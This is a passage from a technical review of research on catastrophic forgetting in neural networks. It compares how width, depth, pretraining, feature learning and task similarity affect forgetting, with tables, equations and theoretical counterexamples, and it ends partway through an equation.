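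Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021) reported in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* that wider networks forget less. They trained fully connected networks on five tasks of rotated digits, and wide residual networks on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks of five categories, with only five passes per task. For each network, they searched over learning rates and batch sizes and kept the best result.

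| Benchmark | Width | Accuracy right after learning a task | Forgetting (points) | Final average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 32 units | 95.5% | 36.9 | 65.9% |
| Rotated digits | 2,048 units | 96.6% | 26.7 | 75.2% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | standard | 81.1% | 37.3 | 47.1% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 8 times wider | 87.5% | 29.4 | 59.7% |

The wider networks learned each task better and forgot less of it. On the digits, widening the network helped about as much as storing 125 to 250 old examples and training on them again. The two methods also worked together. On CIFAR-100 with stored examples, forgetting fell from 24.7 points at the standard width to 18.8 at eight times that width.

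Adding layers did not reduce forgetting. Among residual networks with about 3.6 million parameters, a wide one with 10 layers forgot 29.4 points, and a narrow one with 28 layers forgot 36.2. Mirzadeh and colleagues attribute this to larger gradients in the early layers of deep networks. In their fully connected networks, the first layer's gradient during the fifth task was almost three times as large with eight layers as with two.

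Forgetting also depends on which layer is wide. With three hidden layers of 64 units, forgetting on rotated digits was 37.2 points. Widening only the first layer to 1,024 units cut it to 29.8, while widening only the third did not change it. Widening all three to 1,024 cut it to 27.8. This is hard to explain by laziness alone, because the theorems that guarantee lazy training require every hidden layer to be wide.

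### What width might change

Wider networks have more capacity, but Mirzadeh and colleagues show that capacity cannot fully explain why they forget less. A linear model $w^\top x$ and a network with one hidden layer and no activation function, $v^\top U x$, can compute exactly the same functions. If every input of task 2 is orthogonal to every input of task 1, the linear model forgets nothing, but the network can still forget because training on task 2 changes the output weights $v$, which task 1 also uses.

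The cross-task kernel determines the size of this effect. Consider a network with $m$ hidden units, initial weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, and output divided by $\sqrt m$, where each task has one input of length 1. The kernel between the two tasks is $\frac1m(Ux_1)\cdot(Ux_2)$, an average of $m$ random products whose expected value is zero, so its typical size is $1/\sqrt m$. The kernel of task 2 with itself is about 2. By the drift formula, correcting an error of 1 on task 2 therefore changes the output on task 1 by about $1/(2\sqrt m)$, which is 0.05 with 100 hidden units and 0.005 with 10,000. So width can reduce forgetting even if the features move just as far, because the random initial kernel gets closer to its infinite-width limit, in which these two tasks do not interact.

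Mirzadeh and colleagues found that as their trained networks got wider, the gradients of different tasks became closer to perpendicular and sparser, with more entries near zero. The weights also stayed closer, relative to their size, to the solution of the first task. The researchers connect this last finding to lazy training. If the weights move a distance $D$ during a new task, the loss on the old task can rise by at most $D$ times the steepest slope of that loss nearby, so a smaller $D$ lowers this limit.

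That argument is incomplete because a lazy network still changes its output on the new task by as much as the task requires, however little each weight moves. The resulting change in its outputs on the old task usually does not shrink to zero with width. The two-weight model from the start of the report is exactly linear, and it still loses half of its output on task A. If laziness is the reason that width helps, forgetting should fall with width and then level off at the linear model's value.

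### Scale and pretraining

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, compared networks pretrained on about 14 million photographs with networks that started from random weights. Each network learned five CIFAR-10 categories and then the other five. During the second task, they recorded accuracy on both tasks at many points and for several learning rates. They used these measurements to draw a "forgetting frontier", the best accuracy on the old task for any given accuracy on the new one.

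The smallest pretrained vision transformer, with 5.7 million parameters, lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first task, while the largest, with 86.7 million, lost less than half a percent. Pretrained residual networks also improved with size, but the frontier for residual networks that started from random weights was nearly the same from 14 million to 63 million parameters.

Pretrained networks also learn the first task better, which could have made the comparison unfair. Ramasesh and colleagues therefore stopped training the pretrained networks on that task early, so that their accuracy matched that of the other networks. The pretrained networks still forgot less.

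The result is compatible with the findings of Mirzadeh and colleagues because the two groups enlarged their networks differently. The residual networks here grew by adding layers, from 26 in ResNet26 to 200 in ResNet200, and Mirzadeh and colleagues had also found that extra layers do not help a network that starts from random weights. The result does conflict with the 2020 experiment, which varied width.

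Ramasesh and colleagues also compared the activity that images of different categories produce in the last hidden layer. In pretrained networks this activity was more nearly orthogonal across categories, and the overlap shrank further as the networks grew. Small overlap between tasks also keeps forgetting low in a linear model. But here the small overlap comes from features learned in pretraining, and a theory that linearizes a network around random weights cannot describe how the network learned them.

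### Diminishing returns from width

Guha and Lakshman (2024), in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, tried to turn the benefit of width into a theorem. They assume that when a network of width $W$ trains on a new task, each layer's weights change by at most a constant times $W^{-\beta}$, relative to the layer's size, for some positive $\beta$. A small relative change in every layer can only produce a limited change in the output. Adding up the changes over $s$ later tasks, they find that the outputs on an old task move by at most about

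$$s\,L\,2^{L}\,W^{-\beta}\prod_{l=1}^{L}\lVert A_l\rVert ,$$

up to further constants, where $L$ is the number of layers and $\lVert A_l\rVert$ is the size of layer $l$'s weight matrix.

The result depends mostly on this assumption, which Guha and Lakshman say they have not proved. Their measurements gave a best fit of $\beta=0.31$ on rotated digits and $\beta=0.12$ on rotated pictures of clothing. At those values, halving the relative movement takes about 9 times the width on digits and more than 300 times on clothing. In the lazy limit, the total movement stays about constant while the size of a hidden layer's weight matrix grows like $\sqrt W$, so $\beta$ would be one half and four times the width would be enough. The measured values are smaller, so these networks were moving further than lazy ones would.

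The bound does not prove that forgetting vanishes in very wide networks either, because it contains the sizes of the weight matrices, which can grow with width.

Their experiments used networks with up to 65,536 hidden units, 32 times the largest width Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried. Each network learned five rotated versions of a dataset, with five passes over each.

| Hidden units | Forgetting on rotated digits (points) | Forgetting on rotated clothing (points) |
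|---|---|---|
| 32 | 37.7 | 46.0 |
| 1,024 | 32.6 | 45.3 |
| 8,192 | 28.9 | 44.5 |
| 32,768 | 26.6 | 44.3 |
| 65,536 | 26.7 | 44.6 |

Guha and Lakshman describe the curves as flattening after a width of one or two thousand. On digits, though, each doubling of width gained about one point up to 32,768 units, and only the last doubling gained nothing. The returns diminished in the sense that each further point took twice as many added units as the one before. On clothing, extra width hardly helped at all.

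The linear description predicts that forgetting falls as networks get wider, then levels off well above zero. But one flat step at the end of a curve is weak evidence for it, and other results do not fit. On photographs of house numbers, width made little difference to networks with one hidden layer, and networks with two or three forgot more as they got wider. In wide residual networks, a 20-fold increase in width reduced forgetting only slightly, from 43.8 to 40.1 points on house numbers and from 45.6 to 40.9 on traffic signs.

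### What happens when the networks learn each task well

Wenger and colleagues, who found that no network passed their Jacobian test, also measured forgetting. They trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer on nine tasks of digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. They also trained wide residual networks with 10 layers on split versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. To check whether training was lazy, they measured how far the weights had moved from their initial values by the end of the sequence, relative to the size of those initial values.

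The shallow networks behaved as the kernel theory suggests. Forgetting fell steadily with width, and the relative movement of the weights approached zero.

For the residual networks, the effect of width depended on the length of training. With five passes per task, the wider networks forgot less, but mainly because they reached a lower best accuracy on each task and so had less to lose. With 50 passes, the networks learned each task well, and forgetting no longer fell with width. The weights moved a long way even in networks wider than those used in practice.

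Wenger and colleagues conclude that practical networks are not wide enough to benefit from the kernel regime, and that methods that restrict the weight updates directly, such as orthogonal gradient descent, are more promising than extra width. Their experiment is the strongest evidence of the group against the linear proxy, because the benefit of width disappeared in a realistic setting, a standard image network trained until it performed well.

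This does not explain the earlier result, however, because in Mirzadeh and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-100 the wider residual networks reached higher accuracy on each task after five passes. Both studies used the same benchmark and number of passes, but Wenger and colleagues used one learning rate throughout and batches of 128 images, while Mirzadeh and colleagues tuned the settings for each network and used batches of at most 32. The smaller batches gave at least four times as many steps, so Mirzadeh and colleagues' networks were probably better trained after five passes.

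### How to count forgetting, and how long to train

Measuring forgetting in lost percentage points makes a network that learned its tasks badly seem to forget less, because it had less accuracy to lose. This happened with Wenger and colleagues' wide networks after five passes through the training data. Graldi and colleagues therefore report the relative drop, which they call the catastrophic forgetting rate. They divide each task's loss of accuracy by the best accuracy the network reached on it.

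With $a_{l,j}$ as the accuracy on task $j$ after training on tasks 1 to $l$, and $T$ tasks in all, the rate is

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\frac{\max_{l<T} a_{l,j}-a_{T,j}}{\max_{l<T} a_{l,j}} .$$

Measuring forgetting relative to the accuracy just after learning changes some conclusions but not others. Guha and Lakshman found that forgetting fell on most of their datasets when networks had more than four hidden layers, which they attributed to the deeper networks learning badly in the first place. A relative measure would correct for much of that. Mirzadeh and colleagues' wider networks, however, forgot less by either measure. Dividing their average forgetting by the accuracy just after learning gives a fall from about 39% to 28% on rotated digits and from 46% to 34% on CIFAR-100 as width increases.

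The relative rate is also flawed because it does not correct for guessing. If each task has two categories, a network that has completely forgotten a task still gets about half the answers right. Complete forgetting then gives a relative rate of 47% for a network that had reached 95% accuracy, but only 29% for one that had reached 70%. A badly trained network can therefore still seem to forget less than a well-trained one when both have forgotten the task completely.

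Training length also matters because it affects how much a network's features change. Graldi and colleagues repeated Wenger and colleagues' comparison with networks in the NTK parameterization on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two categories each. The longer the networks trained on each task, the more their features changed, the more they forgot, and the smaller the advantage of the wide networks became. Training the same network for five passes per task or for 50 can therefore put it in different regimes.

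| Study | Networks that started from random weights | Passes per task | Measure | Effect of greater size on forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* | Three image networks, varying width | 30 | Percentage drop | Almost none |
| Mirzadeh and colleagues | Fully connected and residual, varying width | 5 | Points | Falls |
| Guha and Lakshman | Fully connected, varying width | 5 | Points | Falls slowly on digits, rises in some networks on house numbers |
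| Wenger and colleagues | Residual, varying width | 5 | Points | Falls, mostly from poorer learning |
| Wenger and colleagues | Residual, varying width | 50 | Points | Does not fall |

Among the experiments that varied the width of image networks, the two with long training found no benefit from width, and most of those with five passes found some. Training length is not the only difference between the rows, so showing that laziness is the cause takes an experiment that changes laziness directly.

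### Width with and without laziness

Graldi and colleagues ran that experiment by widening the same network under the NTK parameterization, where width makes it lazier, and under μP, where it does not. They trained a six-layer residual network on split CIFAR-10 for five epochs per task. They matched the two versions at a width of 64, so the versions differed only in how they scaled up from there.

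The forgetting rate fell with width under the NTK parameterization but not under μP, where the curves for the wider networks almost coincided. The same was true of a small fully connected network on permuted digits. Greater width therefore reduced forgetting only when it also made the network lazier.

Graldi and colleagues use this to explain the earlier disagreement. In their account, Mirzadeh and colleagues saw a benefit from width because they trained briefly and used the default parameterization, which becomes lazy as width grows. Wenger and colleagues saw no benefit because training for 50 passes at a large learning rate brought feature learning back.

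It is plausible that wider networks forget less because they are closer to linear, but the argument assumes that the default parameterization is equivalent to the NTK one. That holds if the learning rate shrinks in inverse proportion to the width, whereas Mirzadeh and colleagues chose their learning rates from the same short list at every width. They also measured how far the weights moved but not how much the kernel changed, so it is hard to say how lazy their networks were.

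### Turning laziness up and down

The comparison of parameterizations covers only two settings, but Graldi and colleagues also varied laziness continuously with their multiplier $\gamma_0$, from near 0 (lazy) to 1 (μP). After each task, they recorded the network's hidden activity on that task's images. They then tracked how much the pattern of similarities between the images' hidden activity changed as the network trained on later tasks.

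Up to a threshold value of $\gamma_0$, the features changed very little and the forgetting rate stayed low. Beyond it, both rose sharply. Across all the widths and values of $\gamma_0$ they tried, networks whose features changed more also forgot more. They suspect that the learning rate contributes to the sharp rise. It grows with the square of $\gamma_0$ in their setup, and other researchers have found that this is too fast once a network is learning features.

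The effect of width also changes at the threshold. Wider networks forget less below it but not above it, and in the fully connected network, forgetting above it grew with width.

A very lazy network forgets little, but it also learns each new task poorly. As $\gamma_0$ rose from near zero, the error on newly learned tasks fell quickly while forgetting hardly changed. Past the threshold, forgetting rose steeply and learning improved only a little. The final average error was lowest at about $\gamma_0=0.1$ on both split CIFAR-10 and permuted digits. This best value was the same at every width, so one could find it on a small network and keep it while scaling up. By contrast, when the same network trained on all of CIFAR-10 at once, more feature learning and more width were always better.

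Guessing could account for part of the low forgetting rate at very small $\gamma_0$, where the networks learn little. It cannot explain why the rate stays flat as $\gamma_0$ increases to the threshold, because the networks learn their tasks better over that range and so have more to forget.

The best support in the dispute for studying forgetting in linear models is that the lowest error on these benchmarks came near the upper edge of the range where features barely change. A theory with fixed features might therefore describe a well-tuned network reasonably well. But Graldi and colleagues did not compare the forgetting of their networks with that of their linearizations, and a small change in features is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would be. By default, most networks are also trained to high accuracy with substantial feature learning, which puts them outside that range.

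The deep networks that forgot more may have done so because they were less lazy, since adding layers makes the kernel change more during training in both parameterizations. Graldi and colleagues tested a version of μP that also divides the output of each layer's residual branch by the square root of the number of layers, which keeps the amount of feature learning the same at any depth. Forgetting then neither rose nor fell with depth, and the best $\gamma_0$ was again 0.1. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

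### Forgetting in an infinitely wide network that learns features

In the lazy limit, we can calculate forgetting from a fixed kernel. Graldi and colleagues also derived equations for infinitely wide networks whose features change. They used dynamical mean field theory, a method from statistical physics that follows the distribution of units instead of following each unit.

For a network with one hidden layer and the squared loss, let $h_\mu$ be the sum that enters a hidden unit on example $\mu$, let $z$ be that unit's output weight, and let $\Delta_\alpha$ be the correct output minus the network's output on example $\alpha$. As the width goes to infinity, every unit behaves like an independent random draw from one distribution, which follows

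$$h_\mu(t)=\chi_\mu+\gamma_0\int_0^t\sum_{\alpha}\Delta_\alpha(s)\,\phi'(h_\alpha(s))\,z(s)\,K^x_{\mu\alpha}\,ds,$$

$$z(t)=\xi+\gamma_0\int_0^t\sum_{\alpha}\Delta_\alpha(s)\,\phi(h_\alpha(s))\,ds .$$

Here $\chi_\mu$ and $\xi$ are the random starting values, $\phi$ is the nonlinear function, and $K^x_{\mu\alpha}$ is the scaled inner product of two inputs. The sums run over the examples of the task the network is training on at time $s$, so changing the task changes only those examples.

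The distribution of the units gives the kernel,

$$K_{\mu\alpha}(t)=\mathbb E[\phi(h_\mu)\phi(h_\alpha)]+\mathbb E[\phi'(h_\mu)\phi'(h_\alpha)z^2]\,K^x_{\mu\alpha}.$$

The kernel determines how the outputs change, the outputs determine the errors, and the errors feed back into the units. If $\gamma_0=0$, the integrals disappear, so the units stay at their starting values, the kernel never changes, and the network is the linear model of the earlier sections.

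For two tasks, define forgetting as the increase in half the squared error on the old examples. It changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{forgetting}=-\sum_{\mu\in\text{old}}\;\sum_{\alpha\in\text{new}}\Delta_\mu(t)\,K_{\mu\alpha}(t)\,\Delta_\alpha(t).$$

This equation holds at any value of $\gamma_0$. If the network fitted the old task well, its errors $\Delta_\mu$ are close to zero when the new task begins, so forgetting starts slowly and speeds up as the old outputs drift. The linear proxy replaces the changing kernel $K_{\mu\alpha}(t)$ with its value at one moment, so it can go wrong if the kernel between old and new examples grows or shrinks while the network learns the new task.

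The time needed to solve the equations grows with the cube of both the number of examples and the number of tasks, so Graldi and colleagues could solve them only for two tasks with 30 images of digits. In that setting, the forgetting of finite networks approached the calculated limit as the networks got wider, under both parameterizations. The threshold in $\gamma_0$ also appeared at infinite width, so it isn't caused by networks being too narrow.

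### Similar tasks tolerate more feature learning

How lazy a network should be depends on how much the tasks differ. Graldi and colleagues varied the difference on permuted digits by shuffling a larger or smaller square in the middle of each image. At the same $\gamma_0$, the features changed less when the tasks were more alike. The sharp rise in forgetting therefore came at a larger $\gamma_0$, and the best $\gamma_0$ moved towards 1. The paper's list of contributions gives the opposite trend, but its figures and its section on similarity agree with the trend described here. If the tasks are identical, training on them in sequence is ordinary training, where more feature learning is better.

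How lazy a network is therefore depends partly on its data. The same network at the same $\gamma_0$ can be effectively lazy on one sequence of tasks and far from lazy on another. In the reactivation experiments, for example, new categories changed the kernel much more than new proportions of familiar categories did. The linear proxy should be most accurate when a new task requires little change, but there is also less forgetting to explain then.

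The TinyImageNet experiments varied the number of categories in each task, on the assumption that tasks with many categories overlap more. With five tasks of two categories each, the results resembled those on CIFAR-10. Width did not reduce forgetting, and an intermediate $\gamma_0$ was best. With five tasks of 40 categories each, greater width reduced both forgetting and the final error. Forgetting rose with $\gamma_0$ and then fell, and the best $\gamma_0$ was about 1.

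Graldi and colleagues call this the pretraining effect. With 40 varied categories, the first task teaches the network features that also serve the later tasks. Past a certain $\gamma_0$, the features changed no further during the later tasks, however much they had changed during the first, so the network was effectively lazy after the first task.

This matches Ramasesh and colleagues' finding that larger pretrained networks forgot less. It also suggests that a linear theory might work for such a network if the theory starts from the weights after the first task, as Hidekel and Raviv's does.

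### Spare capacity

Two papers from 2026 study how size affects forgetting without relying on laziness. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models and then trained them further on new text, for example Spanish after mostly English. Among models that had reached the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. Pretraining a model of 6 million parameters for longer made it forget more.

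They explain both results by spare capacity. Language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a small model trained on a lot of text is nearly full and must overwrite something to learn more. Their most extreme model was trained on 17,000 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter. The idea that extra parameters reduce forgetting still holds, but the theorems that make it precise for overparameterized linear regression do not apply, because they assume jointly realizable tasks and such a model cannot fit all its data exactly.

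Model size also mattered less than the training data. Marek and colleagues penalized changes in the model's predictions on text similar to its pretraining data, including text the model had generated itself. This removed most of the forgetting, far more than using a larger model did.

They also found that a lower learning rate in the second phase of training reduced forgetting, even though every run continued until it reached the same loss on the new text. Once the learning rate was small enough, lowering it further added steps without reducing forgetting more. This effect is hard to explain with a linear model, because in linear regression trained to a perfect fit, gradient descent ends at the same weights at any learning rate small enough to be stable. The effect must come from something the simplest linear analysis leaves out, such as curvature, the noise from small batches, or stopping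 before a perfect fit.

A wide network may also forget less because different tasks can use different units. Guha and Lakshman forced this by restricting each task to a random tenth of the units in each layer, so that two tasks shared about 1% of them. At a width of 16,384, forgetting on rotated digits fell from 27.9 points to 0.2. Their theorem predicts a much smaller improvement of about a third, because it bounds how far the shared weights move and barely accounts for how few are shared.

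Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, found that some of this separation happens without being imposed. They trained fully connected networks on images with random labels and then on a real classification task, and compared the most active hidden units in the two phases. Wider networks had fewer units that were among the most active in both phases, though at the strictest cutoff the overlap rose again in the largest networks. Wider networks also learned the second task better.

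But Harwani and Zheng were studying how early training hampers later learning, and networks of every size ended with low accuracy on the random labels they had learned first. Reusing fewer units across the two tasks helped the wide networks learn the new task but did not preserve their accuracy on the old one.

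## Which conclusions about linear models fail for nonlinear ones?

The best-known guarantee for linear models is that repeating jointly realizable tasks eventually removes forgetting. In June 2026, Schliserman and colleagues proved that this guarantee fails for some very simple nonlinear models, using a model with four parameters and two tasks. Their model is linear in its input and nonlinear only in its weights, which is enough to let its tangent features change during training.

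### Projections without linearity

The proof concerns homogeneous models. A model is homogeneous of degree $r$ if multiplying every weight by a positive number $c$ multiplies the output by $c^r$. A linear model has degree 1. A ReLU network with three layers and no constant terms has degree 3, so doubling all its weights makes its output eight times larger.

Schliserman and colleagues study training with a weak penalty on moving the weights. On task $t$ the learner minimizes

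$$\mathcal L_t(\Theta)+\lambda\lVert\Theta-\Theta_{t-1}\rVert^2,$$

and they let $\lambda$ shrink to zero. For regression, the weights then end at the perfect fit nearest to the previous weights, which is the same step that the linear analysis uses. For classification with the logistic loss (the cross-entropy loss for two categories), the weights grow without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks, so only their direction matters. After rescaling, they end at the nearest point where every example satisfies $y\,f(x;\Theta)\ge 1$, with the label $y$ equal to $1$ or $-1$. In both cases, training on a task projects the weights onto the set of weights that solve it.

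In a linear model, the set of weights that fit a task's data exactly is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. In a nonlinear model, this set is generally not convex. For example, the model $f(x)=[w_1x]_++[w_2x]_+$, where $[\cdot]_+$ is the ReLU function, can fit an example with input 2 and label 1 using the weights $(0.5,-1)$ or $(-1,0.5)$. Both give the output 1, but the point halfway between them, $(-0.25,-0.25)$, gives 0.

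The two solutions are equally far from $(-1,-1)$. Training from $(-1,-0.99)$ ends at $(-1,0.5)$, while training from $(-1,-1.01)$ ends at $(0.5,-1.01)$. Moving the starting point by 0.02 therefore moves the endpoint by about 2.1.

This breaks the step the linear proofs depend on. Projecting onto a convex set never moves the weights further from any point in the set, so in linear regression the distance to the offline solution never grows, which limits the losses on old tasks. In the two-weight ReLU model, training from $(-1,-0.99)$ raises the distance to $(0.5,-1)$ from 1.5 to 2.1. If the other tasks also required weights near $(0.5,-1)$, training on this task would have moved the model away from the joint solution.

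### Four parameters and two tasks

The counterexample uses a "squared linear model",

$$f(x)=(u_1^2-v_1^2)\,x_1+(u_2^2-v_2^2)\,x_2,$$

which can compute any linear function of its two inputs. Each task has one example with label 1. Up to a small shift, the inputs are $(\tfrac19,1)$ for task 1 and $(\tfrac19,-1)$ for task 2. The tasks are jointly realizable, for example with $u_1=3$ and the other weights at zero.

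Training starts with all weights at zero. The nearest solution to task 1 raises $u_2$ to 1, since using $u_1$ would mean raising it to 3. Task 2 then needs a coefficient of $-1$ on the second input, and the nearest weights that give it are $u_2=0.5$ and $v_2=1.12$. The model now outputs $-1$ on task 1, so it misclassifies that task. Returning to task 1 changes the same two weights again. Schliserman and colleagues prove that $u_1$ never moves, because a solution that uses it is always more than 2.7 from the current weights, while one that leaves it at zero is always within 1.5.

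Forgetting here means the largest hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y\,f(x))$, on an old task. One of the two tasks has a hinge loss of at least 1.5 after every round, however often the tasks repeat. In the regression version, the squared error on one of the two tasks is always at least 3.

A linear model trained on the same two examples with the squared loss also swings between them at first, but its error on the older task shrinks by 2.4% each round. After 200 rounds it outputs 0.99 where the target is 1. Catastrophic forgetting in linear regression requires an ever-growing number of tasks, but two are enough for the nonlinear model.

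Linearizing the squared model does not restore the guarantee either. After task 1, the only nonzero weight is $u_2=1$, and the only nonzero tangent feature is the one for $u_2$. This feature equals 2 on task 1's input and $-2$ on task 2's, so the linearized model can raise one output only by lowering the other. It therefore cannot solve both tasks, although the original network can.

Schliserman and colleagues note that the failure persists across a range of datasets and for any task order, and that similar constructions produce it from random starting weights within a bounded region.

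This result depends on the training rule, however. In a linear model, gradient descent and training with a vanishing penalty lead to the same weights, but in the squared model they can lead to different ones. Gradient descent changes $u_1$ at a rate proportional to its current value, and both tasks push it upward, while they push $u_2$ in opposite directions. If all four weights start at 0.1 and training takes very small gradient steps on the squared loss, $u_1$ grows from round to round, and after eight rounds the model fits both tasks to within 1%. The theorem proves that training with a weak penalty can keep forgetting indefinitely, but this example does not show the same for ordinary gradient descent.

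### Near a joint solution, the linear picture returns

Schliserman and colleagues also prove that forgetting does vanish if training starts close enough to weights $\Theta^\star$ that solve every task. With $M$ tasks in random order, the expected distance to the set of joint solutions after $k$ rounds is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{k}{M}\cdot\frac{r^2}{4G^2\lVert\Theta^\star\rVert^2}\Big)$$

times the initial distance. Here $G$ bounds how steeply the output changes with the weights. For tasks in a cycle, $M^2$ replaces $M$. The forgetting is at most $G$ times the distance, so it falls exponentially too. For linear models these rates match what Evron and others had proved for linear classifiers in 2023, without any condition on the start.

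An exponential bound eventually falls faster than the $1/k$ bound for linear regression, but its rate depends on the problem, while the $1/k$ bound holds for all jointly realizable tasks. Because the model is homogeneous, $G\lVert\Theta^\star\rVert$ is at least $r$. With ten tasks in random order, the exponential bound falls by a factor of $e$ every 40 rounds at best, and only every 4,000 rounds if $G\lVert\Theta^\star\rVert$ is ten times $r$.

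The required starting region is small, with radius $\varepsilon r/(\beta\lVert\Theta^\star\rVert)$, where $\beta$ bounds the curvature of the output in the weights and $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the number of tasks grows. A linear model has no curvature, so the region is the whole space. For a model of degree 2 and ten tasks, the radius is at most 0.6% of the length of $\Theta^\star$. The proof requires a radius this small, but the true region may be much larger.

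The theorem also requires the output to be a smooth function of the weights, which excludes ordinary ReLU networks but allows squared ReLU. For regression, no label may be zero. Schliserman and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models might start close enough, since they often have a small loss on a new task before training on it.

### Similar features and similar readouts

Linear theory also predicts which pairs of tasks interfere, but its predictions do not always hold for networks that learn features. In a network with one hidden layer, the first layer computes features and the output weights, or readout, combine them. Two tasks can be similar in their features or in their readouts. Classifying digits as odd or even and classifying them as small or large can use the same features with different readouts. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but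 could share a readout.

These examples come from *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021), which studies networks whose weights move substantially. In its setup, a "teacher" network labels random inputs and a "student" network learns to reproduce the labels. Each of two teachers defines a task, and the student uses the same first layer for both tasks but a separate readout for each. At infinite width, the fixed-kernel theory predicts no forgetting when tasks have separate outputs, so this setup isolates interference that a fixed kernel leaves out.

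Every training step uses a fresh example, so training error and test error are the same. For a student with few hidden units and a very large number of inputs, the error depends on the first-layer weights only through the inner products between the weight vectors of the student and the teachers. Lee and colleagues derived differential equations for these inner products, and the solutions closely matched simulations of networks with 10,000 inputs.

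Each teacher had one hidden unit and the student had two, enough to copy both teachers exactly. Task similarity was the cosine between the teachers' first-layer weights, and forgetting was the rise in error on the first task after training switched to the second. Forgetting was greatest at intermediate similarity, as it is in several linear models. When the teachers' features were identical, the student forgot quickly at first, then recovered until forgetting was low.

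Learning the first task could keep the student from learning the second. Similar teachers gave the student a head start, but its error on the second task then stopped falling, and only students whose two teachers were nearly orthogonal learned the second task well. A student that got stuck could have learned the same teacher easily from random weights. In a linear model, by contrast, gradient descent fits a realizable task from any starting point, so earlier learning can change which solution it finds but cannot stop it from finding one.

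To vary the readouts, Lee and colleagues turned to networks with hundreds of hidden units, dividing the output by the number of units so that the features keep changing at any width. They had no solvable equations here and relied on simulations:

- High readout similarity made forgetting start faster, while features and readouts contributed about equally to how quickly the second task improved.
- The peak of forgetting was lowest when the features were orthogonal and the readouts identical. By the end of training, it was lowest when the tasks were identical in both.
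- At a fixed total similarity, forgetting was worst when features and readouts were about equally similar.

Part of this does not require changing features. In the linear model of *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, a few hidden numbers determine both inputs and answers. If $\rho_a$ is the correlation between the two tasks' input features and $\rho_b$ the correlation between their readouts, the expected error on the first task after both is

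$$\rho_a^2\,(\rho_a^2-2\rho_a\rho_b+1)$$

times that of an untrained model. With $\rho_a=0$ there is no forgetting whatever the readouts, and with $\rho_a=1$ and $\rho_b=0$ the error is twice that of an untrained model. With $\rho_b=1$ the formula reduces to the one Goldfarb and colleagues found for very large models.

In the linear model's formula, more similar readouts never increase forgetting, but in the simulations of Lee and colleagues, forgetting usually peaked at an intermediate readout similarity. The comparison is loose because the linear model uses one output layer for both tasks.

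The evidence that forgetting is worst at intermediate task similarity is also mixed for nonlinear networks. Lee and colleagues reproduced the effect with eight ReLU units on images of clothing, where the second task was an interpolation between the first and a different one. But in their teacher-student experiments with ReLU, the peak disappeared as training continued, and eventually more similar tasks led to less forgetting.

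### Thresholds that depend on width

*Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2025) covers a case where the linear description works and one where it breaks down. It models training as a random draw from the weights that fit the current task, favouring small weights and small changes from the previous task's weights. The results below are for the limit in which the network makes the smallest change that fits the new data. Forgetting is the squared error on the first task's training data after training on the second, as a fraction of the error from always answering zero.

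When all tasks share one readout and the network is infinitely wide, a simplified version of their theory keeps the hidden layers fixed, so that learning is linear regression on random features. Forgetting after two tasks is then

$$F=2\,(\gamma_{\rm RF}-\gamma_{\rm rule}).$$

The quantity $\gamma_{\rm RF}$ measures how much the readouts needed for the two tasks lie in feature directions that both tasks use, and $\gamma_{\rm rule}$ measures how well the readouts agree in those directions. Tasks conflict if they use the same features to produce different answers. For two unit-length inputs with cosine $c$ and the same correct output, the formula gives $c^2(1-c)^2$, as in the linear analysis.

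Shan and colleagues tested this on tasks built from CIFAR-100 images, varying how many images the tasks shared and how many labels flipped. The conflict predicted forgetting accurately, while the overall overlap between the tasks' inputs did not matter by itself. Over longer sequences of low-conflict tasks, forgetting soon leveled off when the tasks were similar to each other and accumulated slowly when they were dissimilar.

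With a separate readout per task, a finite network behaves quite differently. The outcome depends on the load $\alpha$, the number of examples per task divided by the number of hidden units, and on a similarity score $\gamma_{\rm sim}$ between $-1$ and 1. If $\alpha$ is below 1, a new readout can fit the new task alone, so the hidden weights stay put and the network forgets nothing. Above 1 the hidden weights must move. The theory then predicts an abrupt change at

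$$\alpha_c=\frac{1}{\gamma_{\rm sim}^2}.$$

In one example, the second task is MNIST with 15% of the pixels shuffled, which gives $\gamma_{\rm sim}=0.56$ and $\alpha_c=3.19$. The table gives the corresponding widths for tasks of 3,000 examples each.

| Hidden units | Forgetting of task 1 | Learning of task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3,000 | None | Works, but test error grows without limit as the width approaches 3,000 |
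| 940 to 3,000 | None | Fits the training data, but test error grows without limit |
| Fewer than 940 | Some | Works |

In the middle range, the hidden activity changes only in directions that the old readout ignores. This protects task 1 perfectly but gives task 2 no useful features, so the task 2 readout weights become very large to compensate. Shan and colleagues call the result "catastrophic anterograde interference". The range is wider when the tasks are less similar. If $\gamma_{\rm sim}$ is zero or negative, the network stays in this range no matter how many examples each task has.

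Linear regression has a version of the blow-up at $\alpha=1$, where the number of examples matches the number of features, but no counterpart to the switch at $\alpha_c$, which occurs because the hidden features must change. The theory covers one hidden layer and two tasks, but the same three ranges appeared in networks trained by gradient descent and in longer task sequences. The failure to learn also depends on the penalty being extreme. In tests at $\alpha=3$ with fully shuffled or fully split digits, a moderate penalty kept the test error on both tasks close to the error the network would reach on each task alone.

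### A linear model of changing representations

Not every use of linear mathematics in this field relies on the neural tangent kernel. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, use a small model to study how a network's internal representations change. They borrow the assumption that a layer represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in its activity. Their model outputs

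$$\hat y(x)=w^\top\sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i,$$

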